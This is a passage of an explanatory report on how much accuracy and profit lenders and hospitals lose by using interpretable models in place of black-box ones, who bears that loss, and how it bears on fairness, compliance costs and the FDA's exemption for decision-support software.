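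They then used SHAP to rank the inputs by their influence on XGBoost's predictions. An EBM trained on the top ten did about as well as one trained on all of them. This method resembles distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a black box's outputs, except that the EBM learned from actual repayments and XGBoost was used only to choose the inputs. A lender could have skipped XGBoost, because logistic regression and the full EBM ranked almost the same ten inputs highest.

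Adding nine terms for pairs of inputs improved performance by at most 0.4 percent on any measure. One pair term in the full model implied that people who borrow less and earn more are more likely to default, which loan officers would find implausible. Leaving such terms out barely reduced performance and made the model easier to defend.

Two features of this test favor the simple model. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so XGBoost might have performed better with more tuning. The data are also only weakly predictive. Every model has an AUC of about 0.67, which means it misranks roughly one in three pairs of borrowers with different outcomes, and inputs with so little information give a complex model few subtle patterns to find.

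The dataset from the 2018 credit-scoring contest that Rudin cites has more signal. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes an additive model for it that combines related inputs into group scores, then combines those scores into one risk estimate. The model reached an AUC of about 0.80, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy compared with a black box. Most contestants, however, had built black boxes and explained them afterward.

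### Logistic regression

Losses are larger with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used the same Taiwanese credit card data as Koklev. Their logistic regression trailed XGBoost by 0.056 of AUC, or about 7 percent. Monotonicity constraints had reduced performance by 1.1 percent on those data, so the loss from the stricter restriction was more than six times as large.

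Some of that gap reflects how well the analysts built the scorecard. In *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?*, Tran and Nguyen (2026), who work at the Vietnamese lender Mcredit, also fitted a logistic scorecard to the Taiwanese data. Their scorecard reached an AUC of about 0.736, against roughly 0.72 for Kanziga and colleagues. Both teams grouped input values into brackets before fitting, as scorecard builders usually do. The comparison is rough because the test accounts may differ, but it suggests that the penalty could fall from 0.056 to about 0.04 without changing the type of model.

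Kanziga and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy while keeping the readable part. Their hybrid starts from the logistic regression's probability and adds a correction from boosted trees that have learned its errors. It matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776. However, the logistic part supplied at least 90 percent of the score for only 6.3 percent of accounts. Most of those accounts were very risky, partly because the formula for the logistic share tends to give higher values when predicted risk is high, as the researchers acknowledge. Where the correction dominates, the lender has to explain it with SHAP, as with any other black box.

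Wider surveys give a similar range for simple regression. A 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, which Kanziga and colleagues treat as their baseline, found that ensembles gained 3 to 5 points of AUC (0.03 to 0.05). *Measuring the model risk-adjusted performance of machine learning algorithms in credit default* (Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez, 2022) collected published comparisons with logistic regression. Reported AUC gains reached 20 percent but did not rise steadily as the methods became more complex. The paper's own test found gains of up to 5 percent.

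The penalty may not show up at all in small datasets. On German Credit, Tran and Nguyen's scorecard slightly beat gradient boosting, with an AUC of 0.801 against 0.798, but the test had only 300 loans. When they redrew the split 50 times, the scorecard's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.025, so a real penalty of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed.

### Rules short enough to read aloud

A formula can be fully transparent but too long to use. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with a model that raises each input to a fitted power and multiplies the results. They simplified it in different ways and tested each version as a standalone model.

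Their measure, PR-AUC, is higher when a model identifies rare defaulters without raising many false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and a random one scores the default rate.

| Version | Lending Club | Taiwan credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.886 | 0.380 |
| Weak inputs removed | 0.885 | 0.377 |
| Only the direction of each input kept | 0.642 | 0.381 |
| Scorecard with one cutoff per input | 0.329 | 0.303 |
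| Count of warning signs | 0.300 | 0.334 |
| Random ranking | 0.101 | 0.221 |

Removing inputs barely reduced performance, including in one of the Lending Club runs, which went from 42 inputs to seven. The large losses came from turning numbers into yes-or-no conditions, which treat a borrower just above the cutoff the same as one far above it. On the Taiwanese data, counting the warning signs worked better than weighting them.

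Lumadjeng and colleagues put every cutoff at the median to isolate the effect of yes-or-no conditions, so the drop from 0.885 to 0.329 doesn't show how much performance scorecards lose in general. A professional would choose the cutoffs carefully and use several brackets per input. The inputs in the Lending Club column also include the total interest received and the size of the last payment, which exist only after the lender has paid out the loan. A model with these inputs might help to monitor existing borrowers, but it can't be used to decide on applications. The comparison includes no black-box model, so the results show how much performance is lost through simplification, but not how far any version is from the best available model.

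Readers didn't always prefer the most simplified version. Among 34 people who compared the rules, those working in finance or risk chose the directions-only version in 57 percent of assessments and the two point-based versions in 29 percent. AI researchers mostly preferred the point-based versions. The finance professionals favored the version that lost less accuracy, but this was a coincidence, since nobody saw the accuracy figures.

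### Turning AUC into money

A lender cares about defaults and income, and Tran and Nguyen give formulas that convert AUC into both. They assume that the scores of good and bad borrowers form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.80 puts them about 1.2 apart. The lender picks a cutoff, approves everyone above it, and gets some of each group:

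profit per applicant = r × (share who are good and approved) − L × (share who are bad and approved)

Here r is the income from a repaid loan and L is the loss on a default. Take 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and a lender that approves 7,500. With the values Tran and Nguyen use, r = 1,500 and L = 9,000 in an arbitrary currency, the formulas give:

| AUC | Defaults among 7,500 loans | Profit per loan |
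|---|---|---|
| 0.801 | 354 | 1,004 |
| 0.791 | 370 | 982 |
| 0.745 | 442 | 881 |

In the second row, AUC falls by 0.01, slightly more than it does with monotonicity constraints on the Taiwanese data, and profit falls by about 2 percent. In the third row, AUC falls by 0.056, as it does with Kanziga and colleagues' logistic regression, and profit falls by 12 percent. A seemingly small drop in AUC can therefore reduce profit considerably when one default wipes out the income from six good loans.

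The bell curves are an assumption. To check the predicted default rates against the German data, Tran and Nguyen made their scorecard progressively worse by adding noise. The predictions were off by at most 0.13 percentage points. Scores on the Taiwanese data fit the bell shape less well.

Lenders with riskier applicants also have more to lose from a less accurate model. Suppose a lender wants to approve 75 percent of applicants and keep defaults among them to 4 percent. If only 4 percent of all applicants would default, it can approve people at random. If 10 percent would default, it needs a model with an AUC of 0.83. At 20 percent it needs 0.95, which is higher than most credit models achieve.

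### Why the model with the higher AUC can earn less

AUC counts every pair of borrowers equally, but a lender's profit depends only on which borrowers it approves. Suppose ten people apply and two of them, marked D, will default. A repaid loan (R) earns €100, a default costs €600, and the lender approves the five people its model ranks as safest.

| Rank, safest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
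|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | R | R | R | R | D | R | R | R | R | D |
| Model B | R | R | R | R | R | D | D | R | R | R |

Of the 16 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, Model A orders 12 correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, and Model B orders 10 correctly, for an AUC of 0.63. Yet Model A's lender approves a defaulter and loses €200, while Model B's lender earns €500. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks one defaulter last, but this earns the lender nothing, since it would also have refused that person at rank 6. Even with the best cutoff, which approves four people, Model A's lender would earn €400, still less than Model B's.

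Real scores show the same effect in a milder form. *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring* (2024) shows that models with equal AUC, the area under the ROC curve, can bring a lender different economic benefits. The curve plots the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, at every possible cutoff. Two curves can enclose the same area and still differ at the cutoff the lender uses. The paper therefore recommends reporting the curve's shape along with the AUC.

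Tran and Nguyen found that the shape of the score distribution matters more for some goals than for others. Across the nine shapes they tried, a lender needed an AUC between 0.825 and 0.838 to reach the target of 75 percent approvals and 4 percent defaults, but anything from 0.71 to 0.78 to reach a profit target. The approval target fixes how many applicants the lender accepts. The most profitable cutoff is the score at which an applicant is six times as likely to repay as to default, and the number of applicants who meet it depends on the shape of the distribution.

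### A simulated investment

Records from a large trade credit insurer, which covers suppliers against customers that don't pay, show how far AUC and returns can diverge. Researchers trained a dozen types of model on 2019 data about European companies and tested them on each of the next three years. They first checked the models against the European Central Bank's requirements and excluded three types, including the random forest, that could not sort borrowers into the required seven risk grades.

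The researchers then simulated investing €100 in every one-year credit that a model graded as safe enough. The interest rate covered the lender's funding costs, plus a margin of 0.5 percent and a premium equal to the model's estimate of the default risk. On a credit with an estimated risk of 1 percent, the lender would earn €1.50 if the company repaid. If the company defaulted, the lender would lose 45 percent of everything owed, or about €47.50, which is roughly the profit on 32 repaid credits.

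The best black box, a neural network, earned roughly 15 to 20 basis points a year more than the best additive model. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so that is €1.5 million to €2 million a year on a portfolio of €1 billion. The neural network's lead over logistic regression and other traditional models was about 25 to 30 basis points. Forcing ten of the additive models' curves to only rise or only fall, as an expert would expect, did not change returns.

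The gap widened as the imaginary lender took more risk. The models disagree mainly about borderline companies, which a cautious lender refuses anyway, so a better model pays off only for a lender willing to consider them. With a cutoff one grade stricter than in the main test, an additive model earned the most.

Interpretable models won't necessarily lose 15 to 20 basis points in other settings. The researchers left interactions between inputs out of the additive models to keep them readable, while the neural network could use them. Allowing a few pairs of inputs to interact might have closed part of the gap. The tests also set loan prices using each model's own risk estimates. Overestimating a company's risk could therefore raise the price it paid, up to a cap, without sending it to a cheaper lender, although real borrowers would switch. The test period also fell largely during the pandemic,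 when company finances were unusual.

The neural network also had one of the lowest AUCs in the test. XGBoost had the highest in all three years, with the EBM close behind. A lender that chose its black-box model by AUC, as most lenders do, would have picked XGBoost and earned no more than it could have with an additive model. Using an interpretable model would have reduced the lender's earnings only if it would otherwise have known to choose the neural network.

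### Capital as well as profit

Better predictions can also reduce the capital a bank must hold. *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, 2021) estimates the reduction using about 75,000 loans from a large Spanish bank. It compares XGBoost with Lasso, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights of weak inputs or drops them. Using XGBoost instead of Lasso would have cut the bank's capital requirement by 12.4 to 17 percent, depending on the type of loan.

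Much of the saving comes from sorting loans more finely. Supervisors want a bank to group its loans so that risk is similar within each group and different between groups. Alonso and Carbó began with 50 groups and merged them until both conditions held, which left eight for XGBoost and six for Lasso. Lasso gave many loans nearly the same score, so the researchers could not split those loans further.

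Coarse risk groups increase the capital a bank must hold because required capital rises with risk at a slowing rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loan needs €4 of capital at a default risk of 0.5 percent, €7 at 1.5 percent and €8 at 2.5 percent. A bank that can tell a 0.5 percent loan from a 2.5 percent loan needs €12 for the two, but a bank that treats both as 1.5 percent loans needs €14 for the same two loans.

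A bank that held €100 million of capital against these loans could replace €12 million to €17 million of it with borrowed money. If its owners expect a return 8 percentage points above what borrowing costs, this adds about €1 million to €1.4 million to annual profit. The bank would also have less capital to absorb losses, so the switch is a real improvement only if XGBoost's estimates stay accurate in a bad year.

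### Which comparisons are fair?

The Spanish estimate of 12.4 to 17 percent measures what a bank gains by switching from Lasso, a linear model, to XGBoost. That is the gain a bank would lose under a rule forbidding anything more flexible than regression, but none of the main credit and AI laws goes that far. A rule that only required a readable model would let the bank use an EBM, which might sort loans nearly as finely as XGBoost. Some of the gain may therefore be available without a black box, though nobody appears to have run that calculation on the Spanish data.

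A comparison also needs to hold the inputs fixed. When a bank replaces a five-variable regression with boosted trees that use 87 variables, part of the improvement comes from the 82 extra variables, which an additive model could also use. Alonso and Carbó separated these effects by varying the number of loans and inputs, and found that the more flexible models kept an advantage with the same information. But limiting both models to ten inputs may understate the black box's advantage, because it has fewer combinations of inputs to use.

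A fair test also compares the model a lender would choose freely with the best one it could build under the rule, with similar time and skill spent on each. The loss will look too small if XGBoost is left untuned, and too large if the scorecard sets every cutoff at the median. Tests of additive models come closest to this standard, and their results suggest a loss against boosted trees that is too small to measure on most public datasets.

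None of these credit studies tested tabular foundation models, which now lead general benchmarks by a wide margin. If those models do as well on loan applications as they do elsewhere, additive models lose more performance than any of the additive-model comparisons here indicate. The foundation models' advantage may be smaller on credit data, because many loan datasets are large and have only a few well-understood inputs, but this is a guess.

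The data also have a gap that better models can't fix. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so repayment data mostly describe applicants whom some earlier model approved. Tran and Nguyen point out that this can make a model's AUC look better or worse than it would be among all applicants. The people about whom a simple and a complex model disagree most may be the ones the lender has always refused, so there is no record of which of them would have repaid.

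## Do lenders or borrowers bear the loss in credit?

Borrowers probably bear most of the loss when a rule covers every lender, because they can't avoid it by borrowing elsewhere. A lender bears most of it when its rivals remain free to use better models. Nobody appears to have measured how an interpretability rule changes interest rates, so both claims are theoretical. The evidence is better on how a weaker model shifts costs between borrowers, and these shifts can be much larger than the average loss.

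### Splitting the average loss

Economists work out who bears a cost from two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which borrowing changes when the interest rate rises by 1 percent. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which lending grows when the rate that lenders keep rises by 1 percent. For a small added cost:

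borrowers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

The formula holds because every loan has both a borrower and a lender, so borrowing and lending must fall by the same amount. Borrowing falls in proportion to borrowers' share of the cost times the elasticity of demand, and lending falls in proportion to lenders' share times the elasticity of supply. The formula gives the only split of the cost that makes these two reductions equal.

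Suppose a rule makes every lender use a weaker model, which costs them 20 basis points a year, the upper end of the gap between the neural network and the best additive model in the trade credit simulation. On a €10,000 loan, that is €20 a year. With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, borrowers bear 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent, of the cost. The borrower pays €15 more a year and the lender earns €5 less.

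These elasticities are invented, but the direction is plausible. Lenders can move money into bonds or other kinds of loans fairly easily, while someone who needs a car to get to work may borrow at almost any ordinary rate.

The result changes if the rule covers only one bank. Its customers can go to a rival, so demand for that bank's loans might have an elasticity of 12. Customers then bear 3 / (3 + 12), or 20 percent, which is €4, and the bank bears €16. American banks are partly in this position, because they face examiners and many online lenders do not.

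Borrowers who can't shop around bear more of the loss. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, their share rises to 86 percent, or about €17. People with damaged or short credit records usually get fewer offers, so they are likely to pay more of the cost than people who get many.

The formula also assumes that lenders respond by changing their prices. Where the law caps interest rates, a lender with a weaker model may refuse borderline applicants instead. Those applicants get no loan, which can hurt them far more than paying an extra €15 a year.

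### When safe and risky borrowers pay the same price

The formula leaves out transfers between borrowers. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants with a 2 percent risk of default and applicants with a 10 percent risk, and each wants to borrow €10,000 for a year. For simplicity, assume that a default costs the lender the full €10,000, that the lender's funding costs nothing, and that the lender charges an upfront fee equal to the expected loss.

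A lender whose model can tell safe borrowers from risky ones charges them fees of €200 and €1,000 respectively. With a coarser model, the lender knows only the average risk of 6 percent and charges everyone €600, which is €400 too much for each safe borrower and €400 too little for each risky one. The lender breaks even and the average fee is €600 under both models, so a study of average prices would find no cost. Yet the €400 subsidy is 20 times the €20 in the previous example.

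Safe borrowers may leave if the fee rises from €200 to €600. Suppose each of them values the loan at €500. They gain €300 by borrowing at €200, but at €600 they would not borrow. Once they leave, only risky applicants remain, and the lender has to charge €1,000 to break even. The risky borrowers lose their subsidy, each safe borrower loses the €300 gain, and nobody gains in return. Economists call this adverse selection, and it turns a transfer between borrowers into a loss for society.

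A rival with a better model can shift the loss to the first lender. The rival can offer the safe borrowers a fee of €250 and earn €50 on each. The first lender keeps the risky ones, still charges them €600, and loses €400 on every loan until it notices and raises the fee. A rule that covers only some lenders can therefore make them lose their safest borrowers as well as some accuracy.

### Whose predicted risk changed on Lending Club

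Restrictions on a model can push its predictions for low-risk and high-risk borrowers closer together, though real models rarely confuse a 2 percent risk with a 10 percent risk. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints, then checked whose predicted risk had changed. The constraints pulled predictions toward the average, so high estimates fell and low ones rose.

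The losers were mainly safe borrowers. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, two members of the same team, report that those whose predicted risk rose from a low level were often younger people with higher incomes. The winners included people who later defaulted, whose predicted risk fell more than that of people who repaid. This explains why the constrained model was slightly less accurate, with a difference in the second decimal place.

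Even so, Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints "in principle" would not harm people's access to credit. An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the average predicted risk is 15 percent, a lender refuses anyone above 20 percent, and the constraints move every prediction a tenth of the way toward the average. An applicant at 5 percent moves to 6 percent and is still approved, while one at 20.5 percent moves to 19.95 percent and now gets a loan. If the cutoff is above the average, moving predictions toward the average can only add approvals.

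A stricter lender would get the opposite result. With a cutoff of 10 percent, an applicant at 9.5 percent moves to 10.05 percent, and the lender refuses a fairly safe person. The conclusion depends on where lenders set their cutoffs, which they may move when they change models. The conclusion also leaves out prices. A lender that charges for risk as in the earlier example would still lend to the applicant who moved from 5 to 6 percent, but would charge another €100 on a €10,000 loan.

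The team also ranked the inputs by importance, and the rankings hardly differed between the two models. Loan term, installment size, income and FICO credit score stayed near the top in both. The researchers find this reassuring because the constrained model had learned from much the same information. But a bank reviewer who compared only those rankings would miss that some safe borrowers now looked riskier.

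A scorecard with a few broad brackets groups borrowers more coarsely than a constrained XGBoost model does, so it would probably shift more money from some borrowers to others.

### Can a simple rule be worse for a disadvantaged group?

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that, under their assumptions, for any simple rule there is a more complex one that selects better applicants and also more people from a disadvantaged group. This result runs against the common expectation that simple models are fairer because outsiders can check them.

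In the model, an applicant's features completely determine their quality, regardless of group. Group D is disadvantaged, meaning that the better a set of features is, the rarer it is in D compared with group A. A simple rule fixes the values of some features, ignores the rest, and gives all matching applicants the same score, which is their average quality. Short decision trees work this way, as does any rule that drops some of the features. Efficiency is the average quality of the people approved, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

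The two kinds of borrower from the pricing example can illustrate the theorem. Suppose the 2 percent applicants have a long record of paying rent on time and the 10 percent applicants do not. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants have this record, compared with 40 of 100 in group D. The lender can make 80 loans.

| Rule | Expected defaults | Loans to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rent records and pick at random | 4.8 | 40 |
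| Use rent records for everyone | 1.6 | 32 |
| Use rent records only for group D | 3.6 | 55 |
| Use rent records for everyone and lend equally to both groups | 1.6 | 40 |

The first rule is simple because it assigns all 200 people the same 6 percent risk. Under the third, the lender approves the 40 people in group D who have good rent records, then fills the other 40 places at random from everyone else. Defaults fall and group D gets more loans, which is the kind of improvement the theorem guarantees. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the theorem by finding a set of applicants with the same score that contains either members of D who are better than the set's average or members of A who are worse, then giving those people a separate score. They show that this is always possible.

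However, a lender that cares only about profit would choose the second rule, which cuts defaults by two-thirds but gives group D eight fewer loans than the simple rule does. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but a lender with a black box may not use it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that simple rules give lenders a new reason to discriminate. A lender that sees the rent records learns nothing more from an applicant's group, but one that ignores them could improve its predictions by using the group, because the average risk is 5.2 percent in A and 6.8 percent in D. Everyone in D would then rank lower, including the 40 people with good records. They see a parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on hiring. When local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew, possibly because employers used race to guess who had a record.

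The theorem covers rules that lump different applicants together, so it applies best to short checklists and small trees. It has little bearing on explainable boosting machines, because an additive model that keeps every input doesn't lump applicants together.

### What the data on groups show

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional and machine learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from machine learning than others did. In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, they explain that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups get mortgages, but that the inequality shows up in the interest rates of people who get one.

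A rule that pushed lenders back to traditional models would narrow the gap in interest rates between Black and Hispanic borrowers and others, mostly because the others would lose a larger discount. Lenders would also refuse mortgages to some Black and Hispanic applicants they would otherwise approve. Whether this is fairer depends on how one weighs a slightly cheaper loan for many people against a refusal for a few.

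A more recent study, Alcarva's *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), found that complex models widened the gap in approvals too. It used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, of which 15.2 percent ended in default within a year. It measures fairness by the disparate-impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, so the lender would approve 67 people from a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group for every 100 from an equally large comparison group. A neural network raised AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. This resembles the move from the first rule in the table to the second, which reduces both defaults and loans to group D.

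The logistic regression excluded sensitive attributes, but among people who would have repaid, its approval rate was still 16.5 percentage points lower for the marginalized group. Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a more flexible model can widen such gaps. It may find real patterns that a simpler model misses, which improve predictions for reasons unrelated to the group. Or it may get around the exclusion by reconstructing the excluded characteristic, such as ethnicity, from a combination of other inputs.

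Alcarva then corrected for the disparity. One method, reweighing, gives some cases more weight during training so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the prediction is correct. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. The corrected model was therefore more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression and had a smaller disparity between groups.

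In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia with a much simpler correction. They used American credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, and they compared neighborhoods whose median income was below 80 percent of the area's median with all other neighborhoods.

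With XGBoost and a single approval cutoff, a creditworthy person had a 91 percent chance of approval in a better-off neighborhood and an 85 percent chance in a poorer one. Neither XGBoost nor logistic regression used location, but both predicted less well for poorer neighborhoods, so the difference would remain if a rule required lenders to return to logistic regression.

The researchers then lowered the cutoff for poorer neighborhoods until creditworthy people everywhere had about the same chance. They measured profit as the number of good loans minus four times the number of bad ones, and set the highest result to 1,000:

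| Model and cutoff | Gap in approval of creditworthy people | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one cutoff | 7 points | just under 990 |
| XGBoost, separate cutoffs | 0 points | just under 995 |
| XGBoost, one cutoff | about 6 points | 1,000 |

Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost added about 1 percent to profit, and closing the gap then cost about 0.6 percent, so a lender that did both still gained. In this case the interpretable model was worse for both the lender and creditworthy people in poorer neighborhoods. The profit index is meant for comparing models, not for estimating any bank's earnings.

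The lower cutoff helped more people than it harmed, but some of the people it was meant to help were worse off. In poorer neighborhoods, the share of people who would get a loan and then default rose from 2.3 to 4.1 percent. Meursault and colleagues count these borrowers as losers because a default damages their finances and makes it harder to borrow again.

Neither correction requires a black box. Meursault and colleagues point out that separate cutoffs work with any score. A lender can also reweight the training data for a scorecard. The more accurate model has the advantage of earning enough extra to pay for the correction.

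### People with little credit history

Applicants with thin files (little or no credit history) may have the most to lose from a simple model. Kanziga and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They tested a hybrid model, which adds a boosted correction to logistic regression, on household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They defined a thin-file group by low education, no mobile phone and no formal job.

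Across everyone tested, the hybrid's AUC was 0.015 higher than logistic regression's. In the thin-file group, it was 0.058 higher (0.840 against 0.782). If these figures are right, going back to plain regression would reduce accuracy about four times as much for the thin-file group as for everyone tested.

This evidence is weak, however. The surveys don't record defaults, so the model predicted who had a bank account instead. Having an account depends partly on whether there is a branch nearby, which has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Also, only about 37 of the 1,559 thin-file people in the test had an account, so a few unusual cases could have produced much of the difference.

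In the same study, the opaque correction had a large influence on the scores of 66 percent of rural people but only 48 percent of urban people. The figures were 68 percent for people with at most primary education and 36 percent for the rest. There was no difference between men and women. A lender that used such a hybrid would find it hardest to give clear reasons to poorer applicants.

As with the Taiwanese data, part of this pattern comes from the formula for the logistic share, because rural and less educated people have low predicted probabilities of owning an account. Predictions for the thin-file group as a whole relied slightly more than average on the readable part. The gain in accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to be concerned about simple models than the uneven spread of the correction is to be concerned about hybrids.

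### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a benefit. Alcarva's main ratio counts every approval, while Meursault and colleagues count an approval as a gain only if the borrower repays. According to Meursault and colleagues, Fuster and colleagues treat a borrower as a winner whenever the new model improves their score. That standard makes winners of the Lending Club defaulters whose predicted risk fell, although Meursault and colleagues' standard would class any of them who got a loan as a result as losers.

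European law contains the same conflict. The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), notes that consumer protection in banking often means that firms refrain from lending or selling, whereas the AI Act puts more weight on the danger of excluding people. A model that approves more borderline applicants therefore reduces exclusion but provides less of this protection.

ACPR also distinguishes disparity from discrimination, which requires a judgment about norms and context. In the East African surveys, for example, the hybrid model predicted an account for people with at most primary education 2.5 percent as often as for people with more schooling. Kanziga and colleagues attribute most of that gap to real differences in who has an account. A simpler model would not remove such a disparity unless it stopped predicting accurately.

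The studies also differ in which models they compare. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare a simple rule with the best conceivable complex one, which can treat two people with identical features differently because of their group. Alcarva's neural network widened the gap before correction and narrowed it afterward. Even on the same data, the simple model can therefore look better in a study of uncorrected models and the black box in a study of corrected ones.

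Lenders may not be allowed to make the correction. US fair lending law generally forbids them to favor any protected group, and a neighborhood can be a proxy for race. Meursault and colleagues leave open whether separate cutoffs would be legal, but in 2022 they saw a possible route in special purpose credit programs, which US law lets lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that many kinds of disadvantage, such as a poor school or a remote region, are not legally protected categories, and that lawmakers should know what is lost when they ban the use of group membership.

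An interpretable model may leave smaller disparities than a black box if the law prohibits corrections, though with some loss of accuracy. If corrections are legal, restricting the model is an inefficient way to reduce disparities, and regulators could test for them directly instead.

### Small lenders

A small lender may lose little accuracy by giving up a black-box model, because it often has too few loans to train a good one. But the largest drop in accuracy that Koklev measured was on one of the smaller datasets.

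Compliance is a bigger problem because much of its cost doesn't depend on the lender's size. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews the official cost estimate for California's rules on automated decisions. The rules require businesses to give people notice before use and a chance to opt out. They don't require an interpretable model, but the paperwork is comparable. The state's economists assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They estimated costs in later years at 15 to 30 percent of that.

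At the upper figure, a lender that makes 500 loans a year pays about $66 per loan in the first year and up to $20 per loan in each later year. A lender that makes 100,000 loans a year pays 33 cents per loan in the first year and at most 10 cents after that. If each loan is for $10,000, the small lender's first-year cost is 66 basis points of the amount lent, more than three times the accuracy loss in the example at the start of this section.

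Small firms may also pay more per hour. Rinehart notes that many would have to hire contractors and puts the market rate for front-end engineers at $395 an hour. At that rate, 360 hours would cost $142,200. The estimates of hours are uncertain. The state's economists partly extrapolated them from other rules, and three chatbots Rinehart asked to estimate the same work gave answers from 80 to 730 hours.

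A small lender's owners bear a fixed cost at first. The elasticity formula doesn't describe how such a cost reaches borrowers, because it doesn't make the next loan more expensive, and a small lender that raised its rates by 66 basis points would lose customers to rivals whose costs had barely changed. If the owners later stop lending, their customers bear some of the cost too, especially those whom large lenders don't want. A lender with no local competition can pass on more of the cost from the start.

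Many small lenders buy their scores from a vendor, which can train its model on loans from many clients. A vendor with 200 clients could cover a compliance cost of $32,810 by charging each one $164. But if it charges per score, the fixed cost becomes a cost on every application, which lenders can more easily pass on to borrowers. A lender that can't easily switch vendors has little power to resist a higher fee. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez list dependence on outside technology providers among the risks that supervisors see in machine learning.

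Some small lenders could gain from a rule that requires interpretable models. Meursault and colleagues note that traditional lenders may lack the expertise and computing infrastructure for machine learning, so many would keep using regression with or without the rule. The rule would make it harder for their large rivals to identify and poach the safest customers. A rule that requires only explanations and documentation gives small lenders no such advantage. A large lender can keep its black-box model and spread the compliance cost over, say, 100,000 loans, while a small lender has to recover the same cost from 500.

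## What do interpretable models cost in health care, and who pays?

How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends mainly on the kind of data. On tables of patient records, a good interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box. On scans and doctors' notes it can do clearly worse, and patients bear most of that loss, because an insurer can pay for late treatment but can't restore lost health. But people can find dangerous errors in an interpretable model before a hospital uses it. There is less evidence that clinicians catch such errors while treating patients, although an important US rule assumes they can.

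### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat disease. Companies usually have to submit evidence to the agency before they sell such software. In December 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now reads that exemption. The agency issued the guidance on January 6 and corrected it on January 29. Unlike the statute, the guidance isn't binding.

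To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals from lab instruments and sensors. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software.

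The examples in the guidance show how the FDA applies these conditions:

| Software | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches named guidelines | No | A doctor can check the advice |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram report but doesn't show which variables mattered | Yes | A doctor can't check the advice |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Yes | Staff have no time to check |
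| Judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant | Yes | It analyzes an image |

The exemption rewards disclosure, whatever the form of the model, and a company can still sell a black box as a regulated device. The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the inputs, the training data, the method and the test results, "regardless of the complexity of the software", and accepts machine learning as a method. The mammogram product in the table, which used an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases, didn't qualify because its maker didn't disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the key variables behind each recommendation. A maker that disclosed all of this might qualify with boosted trees, although the guidance doesn't make clear whether SHAP values would be good enough. The maker of a scorecard has an easier case, as in credit.

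An interpretable model is still regulated as a device if it fails another condition for exemption. For example, a nurse could add up a five-line sepsis score in her head, but software that uses the same score to sound an alarm is a device. A model that analyzes medical images is also a device, however interpretable it is.

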